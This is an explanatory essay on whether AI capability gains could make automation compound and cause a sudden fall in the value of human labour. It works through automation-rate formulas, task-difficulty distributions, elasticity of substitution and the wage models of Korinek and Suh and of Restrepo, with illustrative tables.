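# Does automation compound? The pace of machine capability gains and the risk of a sudden fall in the value of labour

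## What automation rates measure and what a sudden fall in labour value would be

Automation, the transfer of work from people to machines, is centuries old. Farm workers once threshed grain by hand, and a single combine harvester now replaces dozens of them. Software and simple machines have taken over most of what typists and elevator operators did. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats artificial intelligence (AI) as the latest form of the same process, one that now reaches programming and parts of scientific research. Several measures of what AI systems can do have grown exponentially. Some people infer that the effect on work, however small it looks at first, must eventually arrive suddenly, and that human labour would then lose much of its value in a short time.

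The argument is older than today's AI systems. In 2013 the journalist Kevin Drum, writing for Mother Jones, used the inventor Ray Kurzweil's image of the "back half of the chessboard". One grain of rice goes on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The first 32 squares hold about 4.3 billion grains in total, and the 33rd holds one more than all of them combined. Steady doubling can therefore go unnoticed for a long time and then seem sudden. The economist Robin Hanson, who does not share the worry, describes it in Overcoming Bias' *Lognormal Jobs* as the view that once technology has any visible effect on society, a tsunami is about to hit. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in an essay quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that if exponential progress continues, AI will surpass people at essentially everything within a few years.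 He added that the continuation "is not certain".

Some critics, such as Frase (2011) in *The Perils of Extrapolation*, object to projecting Moore's law (the exponential growth of computer processing power) into the indefinite future. That objection is fair, but it does not settle much about the next ten years, since a trend can easily last longer than its critics expect. It is more useful to assume that exponential growth continues and ask how it would affect work and pay.

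### Capability, tasks and pay

Gains in machine capability are weaker evidence of a sudden fall in the value of labour than they may seem, because how capable machines are, what share of tasks they do, and what people earn are different things.

Capability is what a machine can do. A crude proxy for it in AI is *compute*, the computing power used to train or run a system. Researchers can also measure capability by testing an AI on tasks. They can plot how often it succeeds against how long the tasks take a person, which gives a *success-duration curve*. The curve shows the system's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. An AI with a time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The *project completion rate* is the share of whole projects on which an AI's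 work is at least as good as a professional's. The Remote Labor Index publishes this figure as the "automation rate". That name can mislead, because an AI can pass a test project without taking over any work that people do.

A *task* is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, and a job is a bundle of tasks. The *share of tasks automated* is the fraction of all tasks that machines do at a given time; the rest is the human share. How much a gain in capability adds to the automated share depends on the *task difficulty distribution*, which is how tasks are spread across the levels of machine capability they require. Hanson uses this distribution to answer predictions of an automation tsunami, arguing that with the right spread, exponential gains in computing displace people at a roughly steady pace. Firms also have to reorganise before they can use what machines can do. Brookings'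 *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* points out that earlier technological revolutions showed up in economic data only years or decades later.

The *value of labour* is what human work earns. One can measure it by the real wage, which is pay adjusted for prices, or by the *labour share*, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital.

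The share of tasks that people do and the share of income that workers receive can diverge widely. By Jones and Tonetti's estimate, people did about 67 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and about 19 percent in 2023. Over the same period, workers' share of that sector's income fell from 65 percent to 58 percent. The task figures come from a language model's judgements, so they are somewhat uncertain. But even if automation had run at half the estimated speed, the human share of tasks would have fallen by nearly half, while the labour share fell by about a tenth.

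### The automation rate

The *automation rate* is the fraction of the tasks still in human hands that passes to machines in a year. With β for the automated share, Jones and Tonetti write it as

x = (dβ/dt) / (1 − β)

that is, the yearly change in the automated share divided by the human share. Say there are 100 tasks and machines already do 80. An automation rate of 2 percent then moves 2 percent of the remaining 20, or 0.4 of a task, in a year. When machines did nothing, the same rate moved two whole tasks. So a constant automation rate means fewer and fewer newly automated tasks each year.

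The calculation needs a fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti count only work that has always been necessary, and they treat inventions as new ways of doing it. Farmers tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor, but tilling the soil counts as one task throughout. Without a fixed list, the automated share could fall even if machines still did everything they did before. For example, if machines do 80 of 100 tasks and people take up 20 new ones, the share drops from 80 percent to 67 percent.

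But the rule's fixed list leaves out new work, which displaced workers may end up doing. Summers-Stay and Erusian (2019), in *[ACC] Will Automation Lead To Economic Crisis?*, who began on opposite sides of that question, agreed that AI should not cause mass unemployment until automation outpaces the creation of new jobs. An automation rate alone does not measure how fast new jobs are created.

"Exponential automation" is also an ambiguous phrase. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor at every step (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32), while linear growth adds the same amount (10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60). Logarithmic growth adds the same amount each time the elapsed time doubles, so its yearly steps keep shrinking (0, 10, 16, 20, 23, 26). A *logistic curve* is S-shaped: it looks exponential at first, then nearly straight, then flattens towards a ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, it might run 1, 2, 4,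 7, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84, 91, 95. The first four or five of those numbers are hard to tell from a doubling series. The share of tasks automated cannot pass 100 percent, so any exponential rise in it must eventually slow.

How quickly the human share falls depends heavily on whether the automation rate stays constant, as an illustrative calculation shows. If the rate stays at 2 percent a year, close to Jones and Tonetti's estimate for American private business since 1950, the human share after t years is e^(−0.02t) times its starting value. It halves in about 35 years and falls to a tenth in about 115. If the rate instead starts at 2 percent and doubles every five years, the human share halves in about 13 years and falls to a tenth in about 20.

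| Years from start | Human share left, constant 2 percent rate | Human share left, rate doubling every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 87% |
| 10 | 82% | 65% |
| 15 | 74% | 36% |
| 20 | 67% | 11% |
| 25 | 61% | 1% |

(Percentages of the human share at the start.)

*Compounding automation* is automation whose rate rises over time because automated work helps to automate more, as in the doubling case. A constant rate does not count, even though the human share then shrinks exponentially, and this is one reason people misunderstand each other on this subject. The two paths are also hard to tell apart early, which is worrying for anyone who hopes for advance warning. After five years, in the first row of the table, they are about four percentage points apart before rounding, and an economist whose estimates had an error of that size could not tell which path the economy was on.

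### Weak links

Even on the steeper path, whether pay falls depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

Imagine a furniture maker that needs two tasks, design and assembly. Economists often combine tasks with a constant-elasticity formula, and Jones and Tonetti use one for the whole economy. For two equally important tasks it is

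Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task and σ is the elasticity. If σ is 0.5, this simplifies to Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). With two units of design and two of assembly, output is 1. Software then takes over design and does ten times as much of it. Output rises to 1.82. A hundred times as much design brings it to 1.98, and unlimited design to 2, where it stops, because there are only two units of assembly. When the elasticity is below one, every task is essential in this way. Essential tasks that improve slowly are *weak links*: they limit total output, however productive the other tasks become. With an elasticity of one or more the limit disappears, and unlimited design would mean unlimited furniture.

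The formula also determines how a competitive market would split the income. Design and assembly each earned half before the software. After the tenfold gain, design earns 9 percent, while assembly, the scarce task that people still do, earns 91 percent.

Jones and Tonetti think the elasticity of substitution between tasks is well below one in the real economy. They set it at 0.3 because studies of capital and labour mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model the elasticity between capital and labour is an upper limit on the one between tasks. They also note that the share of American private business income going to information technology has fallen from a peak of about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. An elasticity below one would produce that pattern. Jones (2026) similarly observes in *AI and Our Economic Future*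 that a desktop computer now holds 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but people have not become 100 million times more productive.

How much weak links limit output depends heavily, however, on the exact elasticity of substitution. Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of national income. It would rise by about 18 percent with an elasticity of 0.3, by 50 percent at 0.5, and to more than three times its old level at 0.75.

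Amodei accepts a version of the same idea. According to Fortune (2026), he has invoked Amdahl's law, the computer science principle that a system's slowest component limits its speed, to argue that the part of a job left to people becomes the constraint. He worries that AI is moving faster than past technologies and that a good average outcome may come too late for the workers it displaces.

### Which fall?

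"Labour loses its value" could mean a fall in the average real wage, in the labour share, in employment, or in the pay of one occupation. These measures can diverge sharply, as the example of the furniture maker shows. Suppose that designers and assemblers are equally numerous and that no designer can learn assembly. Once the software is introduced, the designers' pay drops to zero, employment halves, and the labour share falls from 100 percent to 91. Yet total pay, measured in furniture, rises by 65 percent, so average pay rises even if the jobless designers are counted as earning zero. If instead every designer could switch to assembly, employment would not fall and pay per worker would nearly triple.

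The same forces operate in real economies, though these are more complicated. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023), a review of the research, distinguishes a displacement effect (workers lose tasks to capital) from a productivity effect (the tasks become cheaper, which raises output). Automation lowers the labour share at the firms that adopt it, relative to other firms, whether the elasticity of substitution between tasks is above or below one. It can lower displaced workers' real wages if they cannot move to other tasks and the productivity gains are modest. Firms that automate often hire more people than their competitors do, but Restrepo warns against drawing conclusions about total employment from this.

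AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* says that farm machinery replaced the vast majority of jobs in the economy while labour as a whole thrived. Pueyo's *When Will AI Take Your Job* reports that employment in American textiles and in iron and steel grew for nearly a century and then dropped, while productivity rose exponentially throughout. Horses, which could not move into factory jobs, are the standard example of labour losing its value. DeLong's *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (2026) quotes figures from the journalist Annie Lowrey showing that American farms had 26.5 million horses and mules in 1915 and 0.7 million a hundred years later. The average decline was still under 4 percent a year, though figures for only two years cannot show how much of it happened quickly.

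### A test for "sudden"

Economic damage can be terrible even when it is slow. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises a survey in which the economist Michael Strain pointed to the Industrial Revolution, when real wages stagnated for decades. The inference from exponential progress, however, is about a drop that leaves people no time to respond.

A sudden fall in the value of labour can reasonably be defined as a large fall in average real wages within a few years, faster than workers can retrain or savings can adjust. Any threshold is a matter of convention, but a fall of a fifth within five years would clearly count, and the same fall over thirty years would not. The collapse of a single occupation would not count either, however hard it is on the people in it. Some of the gloomier forecasts are borderline by this definition. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes an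 "alarmed" camp in the debate over AI and jobs, which expects AI to substitute for a large portion of white-collar labour over roughly a decade.

The average wage has to include people who have lost their jobs, counted as earning nothing. If five workers earn 20 and five earn 40, the average is 30. If the lower-paid five then lose their jobs, the average rises to 40 among those still employed but falls to 20 across all ten.

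Average pay in this sense equals the labour share multiplied by output per person in the workforce. The labour share was 58 percent in 2023. If output per person stayed flat, the labour share would have to drop to about 46 percent to produce the one-fifth fall in average pay over five years that the test requires. If AI raised output per person by 30 percent over those five years, the labour share would have to drop to about 36 percent. Between 1950 and 2023, the labour share fell by seven percentage points, while machines took over most of the tasks that people had been doing.

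## How exponential progress in machines becomes a rate of automation

The number of tasks a machine takes over as it improves depends on how many lie between its old level of capability and its new one, so a machine that becomes ten times as capable may not take over ten times as many tasks. Robin Hanson built his answer to the tsunami prediction on this point in "Lognormal Jobs", written for Overcoming Bias. He asks readers to imagine that computers need a particular level of computing power to replace people in each kind of job.

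Say there are sixty jobs. Ten of them need 10 units of computing power, ten need 100, and so on up to 1,000,000. Computing power starts at 10 units and grows tenfold every five years. Computers then take over ten more jobs every five years, and after 25 years they do all sixty. Now suppose that computing power grows as before, but all sixty jobs need somewhere between 100,000 and 1,000,000 units. Computers then take over no jobs for the first twenty years and all sixty in the next five.

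Hanson thinks the real economy is closer to the even spread. In a later post, which *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All Jobs* quotes, he supposes that the requirements fall "somewhat evenly over many orders of magnitude" (factors of ten). He allows for some clumping, which would produce bursts and lulls, but he expects automation to proceed at a fairly steady pace over the long run.

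### From capability to an automation rate

Some simple mathematics turns this into an automation rate. Let C be machine capability, growing exponentially at rate g, so that its logarithm ln C rises by g each year. Let F(ln C) be the share of tasks that need no more capability than C, and let f(ln C) be the density of tasks at exactly that level. If machines take over each task as soon as they can do it (firms are slower than that in practice), the automation rate is

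x = g × f(ln C) / (1 − F(ln C))

The fraction compares the tasks at the edge of what machines can do with all the tasks humans still do. So the automation rate is the speed of progress multiplied by the concentration of remaining tasks at that edge.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use two opposite assumptions about the crowding. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can perform every task people can. Their "business-as-usual" case uses a Pareto distribution, with a long tail of ever harder tasks. The share of tasks harder than C is e^(−λ ln C), where a small λ means a thick tail. The density at the edge is λ times that share, so the fraction in the formula is λ and the automation rate stays at λg forever. Some tasks always remain. The tail can also stand for tasks that society chooses to keep human, such as parts of the work of priests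 and judges.

Korinek and Suh set the automation rate, λg, at 0.01 a year, which halves the human share in about 69 years. If capability grows fast, automation this slow requires an extremely thick tail. For example, if capability grows fourfold a year, an automation rate of 2 percent a year requires a λ of about 0.014, which means that each tenfold gain in capability automates only about 3 percent of the remaining tasks.

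Korinek and Suh's other assumption is that human tasks have a maximum complexity, which they argue may be true because the brain has finite computing capacity. They spread tasks evenly on a logarithmic scale up to that maximum. Machines then take over the same number of tasks each year until none remain. If this takes T years, the automation rate after t years is 1/(T − t). With T at 20, the rate is 5 percent at the start, 10 percent after ten years and 50 percent after eighteen. It climbs without limit just before the end because so few tasks remain. Korinek and Suh run this case with 20 years and with 5, because the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton estimated in 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. Wages collapse in both simulations, whereas they keep rising in the Pareto case. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, similarly assumes that the automated share rises in straight-line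 segments with the logarithm of compute until automation is complete.

Hanson's lognormal distribution lies between these assumptions. The logarithm of difficulty follows a bell curve, with a few very easy tasks, many in the middle and a few very hard ones. The automated share therefore follows an S-curve. How long the steep part lasts depends on the width of the bell, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose capability grows fourfold a year. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) uses that figure for the time horizon of AI systems, assuming for simplicity that it doubles every six months. The time from 10 to 90 percent automated is then

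years = 2.56 × s / log₁₀(4)

where s is the standard deviation of difficulty in orders of magnitude, and 2.56 is the distance between the 10 and 90 percent points of a bell curve in standard deviations. If s is five, about two thirds of tasks fall within a ten-billionfold range of difficulty, and the passage takes about 21 years. If s is one, they fall within a hundredfold range, and it takes about 4 years.

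The table compares the wide lognormal case with Pareto and bounded distributions that also take about 21 years to go from 10 to 90 percent.

| Share of tasks automated | Automation rate, Pareto | Automation rate, lognormal | Automation rate, bounded and even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2% | 4% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| 75% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| 90% | 10% | 21% | 38% |

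(Illustrative calculation; rates per year.)

In the lognormal column, the automation rate rises by a little under one percentage point a year, but the number of tasks newly automated each year is much steadier. Between 25 and 75 percent automation, machines take over 4 to 5 percent of all tasks each year, which is the roughly linear displacement that Hanson describes.

A rising automation rate therefore does not prove that automation compounds. In the lognormal and bounded cases, no automated task helps to automate another. The rate rises only because fewer tasks remain and many of them are just beyond what machines can already do.

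### Do tasks cluster near human ability?

The steady pace of automation depends on jobs varying widely in the computing power they need, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Martin Ford, a software engineer, raised one in his book *Rise of the Robots*. If many jobs all needed roughly the same computing power, falling hardware prices could let computers displace them quickly. In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, a review of Ford's book, Hanson (2015) replied that computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years while the rate of job displacement had held fairly steady. He inferred that jobs vary greatly in the computing power they require, and he saw no particular reason to expect that many jobs with similar requirements would soon be automated together.

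That is decent evidence about the jobs computers have already taken, but weaker about the rest. In the sixty-job example with everything bunched at the top, the rate of automation is also perfectly steady for the first twenty years. Hanson's inference also needs a reliable record of past displacement, which he said in the same review he would like to see.

Econlib (2011) raises a related worry, that a long S-curve can look like a straight line near the bottom, before it bends noticeably. Hanson's distribution behaves this way. With the wide spread and fourfold growth, machines take over about 0.3 percent of all tasks a year when they do 1 percent of them, and almost 5 percent a year when they do half. This yearly share grows fifteenfold in 19 years with no change in the pace of technology. However, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already do about 81 percent of tasks in American private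 business, which would put the economy past the steepest part of such a curve.

Although Hanson argued against the tsunami, he wrote in a comment on the Econlib post that he expected "a speedup and a big sudden effect" within a century, adding that the point was not close. He disputed the timing and the inference from exponential growth, but did not claim that automation would stay gradual for ever. His earlier paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, modelled an economy in which computers begin with a few jobs and eventually do most of them. In the 2015 review, he used informal answers from AI researchers to calculate that broadly human-level AI would take more than two to four centuries at the pace they reported, but AI has since advanced much faster than those answers implied.

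The objection to an even spread is stronger when it is based on human abilities. People tend to take the most demanding jobs they can do, since those usually pay better, so many jobs may lie just below the limit of human ability. Most jobs also require perception and movement, which use a considerable part of the brain. If every job needs between 1 and 100 percent of a brain's computing power, and machines need about as much as brains do for the same work, the hardest job needs only 100 times as much computing power as the easiest. Machines whose capability grows fourfold a year would go from the easiest job to the hardest in a little over three years.

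Hanson replied in the comments on Overcoming Bias that real jobs vary widely in what they require. Nobody does the jobs that demand more than people are capable of, and other jobs demand much less. He saw no clear reason why many jobs should cluster right at the limit of human ability. A reader replied that if there are many ways to make a job both harder and more useful, difficulty and value will go together, and jobs will bunch at the difficult end.

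The reader's point seems right about difficulty for people. Employers will give a skilled engineer harder problems if that makes her work more valuable. But the rate of automation depends on the distribution of difficulty for machines, which can be very different. Korinek and Suh note that a basic computer needs one operation to add two numbers, while a human brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. Jobs that are similarly difficult for people could therefore differ by many orders of magnitude in difficulty for machines.

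### Moravec's paradox

*Moravec's paradox*, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the best-known example of a mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines. Formal reasoning has been easy to automate, while perception and movement have been hard. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) uses the paradox to estimate which tasks will be hard to automate.

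Erdil estimates that the brain's connections hold about 100 terabytes of information and the human genome only about 400 megabytes. The genome is therefore too small to specify what a person knows, though it can specify the brain's layout, some instincts and the way the brain learns. He also estimates that a brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations by the age of 30. Leading AI systems already used more compute than that in 2024, and far more data, yet people remained better at many things. He concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for those things.

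Evolution would have refined the brain's algorithms most for skills that are very old and mattered greatly for survival and reproduction, such as sight and movement. Abstract reasoning is too recent to have been refined as much, and basic communication, though old, faced little selection pressure until human culture began to develop quickly.

People differ little in skills that evolution has heavily optimised, so those skills seem easy. Almost everyone can walk across a cluttered room, whereas some mathematicians may be ten times as productive as others. As a rough test, Erdil therefore expects machines to take over a task earlier if the best people are far better at it than the typical person with equal training. Plentiful training data should also make automation happen sooner. His early candidates include the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, writing novels,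 composing music and much of what senior managers do remotely. He expects the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. Teachers and pharmacists do not belong in this later group, because their work demands little dexterity even though they do it in person.

Erdil calls the picture speculative and treats the variation between people as one signal among many. AI companies have since reported that AI is speeding up their own research, which fits his list. This is a fairly weak test, however, because software also has abundant training data, so a forecaster who looked only at training data would have made the same prediction.

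If Erdil is roughly right, the task difficulty distribution has at least two humps, one for desk work and a later one for skilled physical work. The gap between them could be long or short. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) illustrates a long gap in an economy with one cognitive and one physical task. Its assumptions imply that the physical task needs ten million times as much compute as the cognitive one, and compute grows by about 22 percent a year. Machines fully automate the cognitive task after 11.5 years and reach the physical one after 92. But the gap is very sensitive to these assumptions. If compute grew fourfold a year instead, machines would cross the same ten-millionfold difference in about 12 years.

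Korinek and Suh simulate a comparable mixture, which they call a "bout of automation". Machines take over a large share of tasks within a short time, leaving an endless tail of harder ones. The automation rate jumps and later falls back. An observer could learn little about the bout from a steady rate before it or a slowdown after it.

### Evidence on the real distribution

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes one of the few attempts to measure how difficulty varies across tasks, in his case for AI research. He measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to do it, and assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. His data come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and has timed skilled professionals on software and research tasks. He takes the 96 tasks with measured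 times, weights them by hours of work and fits a Pareto tail to those longer than four hours.

The tail index, which serves as λ, is 1.31. Each doubling of the time horizon would then bring about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work within AI's reach. METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, so at face value the remaining human-only work would shrink by 92 percent in a year. The index is about ninety times the λ that would produce a 2 percent automation rate with fourfold growth.

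This result cannot be applied to the whole economy as it stands. The tasks come from software and AI research, where Erdil would expect automation to come early, and they are tidier than ordinary work. Tadepalli reports that METR itself describes them as automatically scored, clearly scoped and requiring little outside context. AI also succeeds only about half the time at tasks as long as its time horizon, and it does not yet do all the work it could do.

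Even for AI research the index is uncertain. Only 15 tasks are longer than four hours. When Tadepalli starts the tail at two hours the index falls to 0.73, and at one hour it falls to 0.52. At 0.52, each doubling would cover about 30 percent of the remaining work instead of 60 percent. A true Pareto tail would give roughly the same index wherever the fit begins. An index that rises with the threshold suggests a tail that thins out faster, as a lognormal or bounded distribution would. The rise could also be an artefact of how METR collected the times. Some of the tests had an eight-hour limit, and of the 31 tasks that METR estimates at eight hours or more, only five have measured times, the longest being 18.5 hours. There are therefore few data in the part of the distribution that would distinguish a constant automation rate from an accelerating one.

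Tadepalli also uses GDPval, a broader set of 1,320 professional tasks from 44 occupations. The task lengths look no more spread out. A quarter of the tasks take two hours or less, half take four or less, and three quarters take eight or less. A lognormal distribution with those quartiles has a standard deviation of only about 0.45 orders of magnitude. If the time horizon grew fourfold a year, the automated share would go from 10 to 90 percent in about two years. If task length alone determined how hard work is for machines, Hanson's spread would be far too wide.

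Other things besides task length surely matter. Erdil's argument implies that an hour of plumbing and an hour of bookkeeping differ greatly in how hard they are to automate. People who build test collections also choose tasks that fit into a test, which removes much of the variation. In another study that Tadepalli uses, researchers asked programmers to submit jobs of two hours at most, which largely excluded longer ones. The true spread is therefore probably wider than in these figures, though nobody can say by how much.

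A better survey would need to list every task, how much time people spend on it, and whether machines can do it. Tadepalli points out that no such list exists even for AI research. Anthropic has sorted its own research work into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only totals.

A complete survey could still go out of date quickly, because the difficulty of automating a task can change as machines take over the tasks around it. Hanson (2019), in *Automation As Colonization Wave*, describes an analysis of American jobs over twenty years. The features that predicted automation stayed the same, but jobs became more suitable for it, by about a third of a standard deviation. He compares this to settlers, who find land easier to farm when there are already farms nearby. Once a machine does one step of a process, its output is more regular, which makes the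 next step easier to automate. For example, a clerk who processes handwritten forms becomes easier to replace once the forms arrive as data. A survey taken today would therefore overstate how hard some tasks will be to automate later. Automation can also continue for years without better technology, as it spreads from each task to its neighbours. Hanson added in a comment that the spread may be uneven. Just as settlers who cross a mountain may find a valley, automating a hard task may make a group of easier ones accessible.

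## How automated tasks change wages in economic models

The same rate of automation can raise wages or make them collapse, depending largely on how much capital there is to do the automated work. Korinek and Suh show how this happens in a model of a whole economy, where capital means everything people can build and accumulate, from tractors to data centres.

In the model, machines can do a share Φ of all tasks and only people can do the rest. One unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one unit of labour would. With K units of capital and L of labour, each automated task gets K/Φ units of capital, and each human task gets L/(1 − Φ) units of labour. The constant-elasticity formula from the furniture example, extended to all tasks, then gives output:

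Y = A × [Φ^(1/σ) K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−Φ)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where A is the general level of productivity and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one.

Labour is scarce as long as each human task has less labour than each automated task has capital. A worker then earns more than a unit of capital does, and people do only what machines cannot. Korinek and Suh think the past 200 years looked like this. As machines take over more tasks, the capital spreads more thinly and the workers crowd into the tasks that remain. The two amounts become equal when

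Φ = K/(K + L)

Beyond this threshold, some people go back to doing automated tasks alongside machines. Output is then A(K + L), and a worker and a unit of capital each earn A. The threshold does not depend on the elasticity, so even if every task is essential, wages can collapse while there are still tasks that only people can do.

### Why wages rise and then fall

Before the threshold is reached, automation has two opposing effects on wages. When abundant capital replaces scarce labour in a task, the remaining human tasks become more valuable, which raises wages (the productivity effect). But the same number of workers then share fewer tasks, which lowers wages (the displacement effect).

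Korinek and Suh work through a case with ten units of capital, one unit of labour and an elasticity of 0.2. Their formulas give the following figures when A is 1.

| Share of tasks automated | Capital per automated task | Labour per human task | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 20.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 80% | 12.5 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
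| 82% | 12.2 | 5.6 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 85% | 11.8 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 88% | 11.4 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Workers get nearly all the gains from automation until about 80 percent of tasks are automated. The wage peaks at around 6.8, is still about 6.7 when 83 percent of tasks are automated, and falls to 1 at 91 percent, a drop of about 85 percent. Output rises throughout.

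The fall is steep because displacement gets stronger as human tasks run out. If output stayed the same, automating one more percentage point of all tasks would cut the wage by about 10 percent when machines do half the tasks, and by about 40 percent when they do nine tenths. Meanwhile, the productivity effect fades because the difference between giving a task to capital and giving it to labour shrinks.

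How long the fall takes depends on the automation rate. Raising the automated share of tasks from 83 to 91 percent, which cuts the human share from 17 percent to 9, takes about 31 years at a rate of 2 percent a year and about 3 years at 20 percent. Even at the slower rate, wages would eventually meet the test for a sudden fall, a drop of a fifth within five years. They would fall by about 8 percent in the first five years, 16 percent in the next five, and more than a fifth in every five-year period after that.

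However, these figures hold capital fixed. That is a reasonable simplification over 3 years but a very poor one over 31, because automation makes capital more profitable, so people build more of it. To stay equally far from the threshold, capital per worker has to grow at the automation rate divided by Φ. When machines do 82 percent of tasks, the required growth is 2.4 percent a year if the automation rate is 2 percent, which seems manageable, but 24 percent a year if the rate is 20 percent.

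The peak at 82 percent assumes ten units of capital per unit of labour, which is an arbitrary choice. With a hundred units, the threshold would be 99 percent. The peak therefore should not be compared with Jones and Tonetti's estimate that machines already do about 81 percent of tasks in American private business.

### The race between automation and capital

When capital can grow, Korinek and Suh prove that wages stay between two limits. The lower limit is the path wages follow when capital is fixed. The upper limit is the path they would follow if investors instantly built all the capital worth building, and it keeps rising as long as there are some tasks that only people can do. At full automation, the upper limit drops to the same floor, A, so no amount of saving can prevent the fall in wages.

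Their four simulations start with machines doing 61 percent of tasks and workers receiving 66 percent of income. The elasticity is 0.5.

| Scenario | Path of automation | Path of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly with output, by about 2 percent a year |
| Full automation in 20 years | Machines take over the same number of tasks each year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
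| Full automation in 5 years | The same, but faster | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, then a long tail slowly | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

Korinek and Suh's parameter values imply a starting wage of about 1.4 and a floor of 0.5, so a worker ends up with roughly a third of her original pay. In the 5-year scenario, this fall is sudden. Output growth meanwhile accelerates, eventually reaching 18 percent a year.

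The burst scenario is the only one in which labour becomes scarce again. Rapid automation first leaves too many workers for the remaining tasks, but investors keep building capital until the human tasks again limit production. Even so, workers would spend several years on about a third of their original pay.

For the case where the automation rate stays constant for ever, Korinek and Suh derive how fast is too fast. With their parameter values, wages grow at twice the automation rate as long as that rate is below 9 percent a year. Between 9 and 18 percent, capital cannot keep up, and faster automation means slower wage growth. Above 18 percent, wages fall to the floor and stay there. (In the middle range their proposition has the labour share tending to one, but their own growth rates imply that it tends to zero, because output grows faster than pay.)

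The historical rate of about 2 percent looks very safe by these numbers, but the margin depends heavily on how productive capital is once machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh set this productivity, A, at 0.5, so capital produces half its own value in output each year. If A were 0.2 and the other values stayed the same, wages would collapse at any automation rate above 3 percent.

Scarce natural resources make the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh assign a tenth of income to a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual case. Labour stops being scarce after 25 years, because the resource limits how much capital is worth building. However, if automation speeds up research and therefore technological progress, A rises, and the wage floor rises with it.

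In the model's 20-year scenario, a government that cared only about wages would leave automation alone until year 14 and then hold it back. Wages would grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all of the output it could have had.

### When pay depends on the price of compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from the end state, an economy with AGI and ever more compute. He assumes that machines can do every kind of work, including physical and social work, with some finite amount of compute. Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, which is work the economy cannot grow for long without, such as producing energy. Other work, such as live performance, may be done entirely by people if compute is worth more elsewhere.

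A worker's pay then depends on how much compute it would take to replace her. If replacing a surveyor for an hour takes 100 units of compute and each unit rents for 0.2, nobody will pay her more than 20 an hour, since machines would be cheaper. But she can also get about 20, because every hour she works frees compute worth 20 in other uses. People whose work has not been automated earn less than the compute to replace them would cost, or employers would have automated that work too.

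In Restrepo's model, the price of compute in terms of goods settles at a positive level, because doubling compute always roughly doubles output. Abundant compute therefore doesn't become almost free and drag wages down with it, contrary to what many people expect. Better algorithms need not hurt workers either. If machines became twice as efficient at everything, replacing the surveyor would take half the compute, but each unit would be worth twice as much, so her pay would stay the same. Her pay would fall if machines improved only at surveying.

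The labour share, on the other hand, tends to zero. Pay stops growing while output grows with compute, so nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute. In Restrepo's model, the labour share cannot exceed human brains' share of total computing power. He estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹, so eight billion brains still have far more computing power in total. If, as an illustration, AGI already existed and compute doubled every year, machines would match brains in about 16 to 23 years, and the cap on the labour share would fall from 90 to 10 percent in little more than six years. Workers' share of income would fall very suddenly, even though their wages would not fall.

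This is why "labour loses its value" can be true of labour's share of output but false of the wage. Suppose output is (√K + √L)², where K is capital and L is labour, so that capital can produce everything alone but people still help a little. Hold L at 1. With 4 units of capital, output is 9, the wage is 3 and labour's share is a third. With 10,000 units, output is about 10,200, the wage is 101 and labour's share is about 1 percent. The wage is about 34 times higher, although workers now add very little to production. Restrepo's title refers to this small contribution. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, whereas in the AGI world nobody would miss us.

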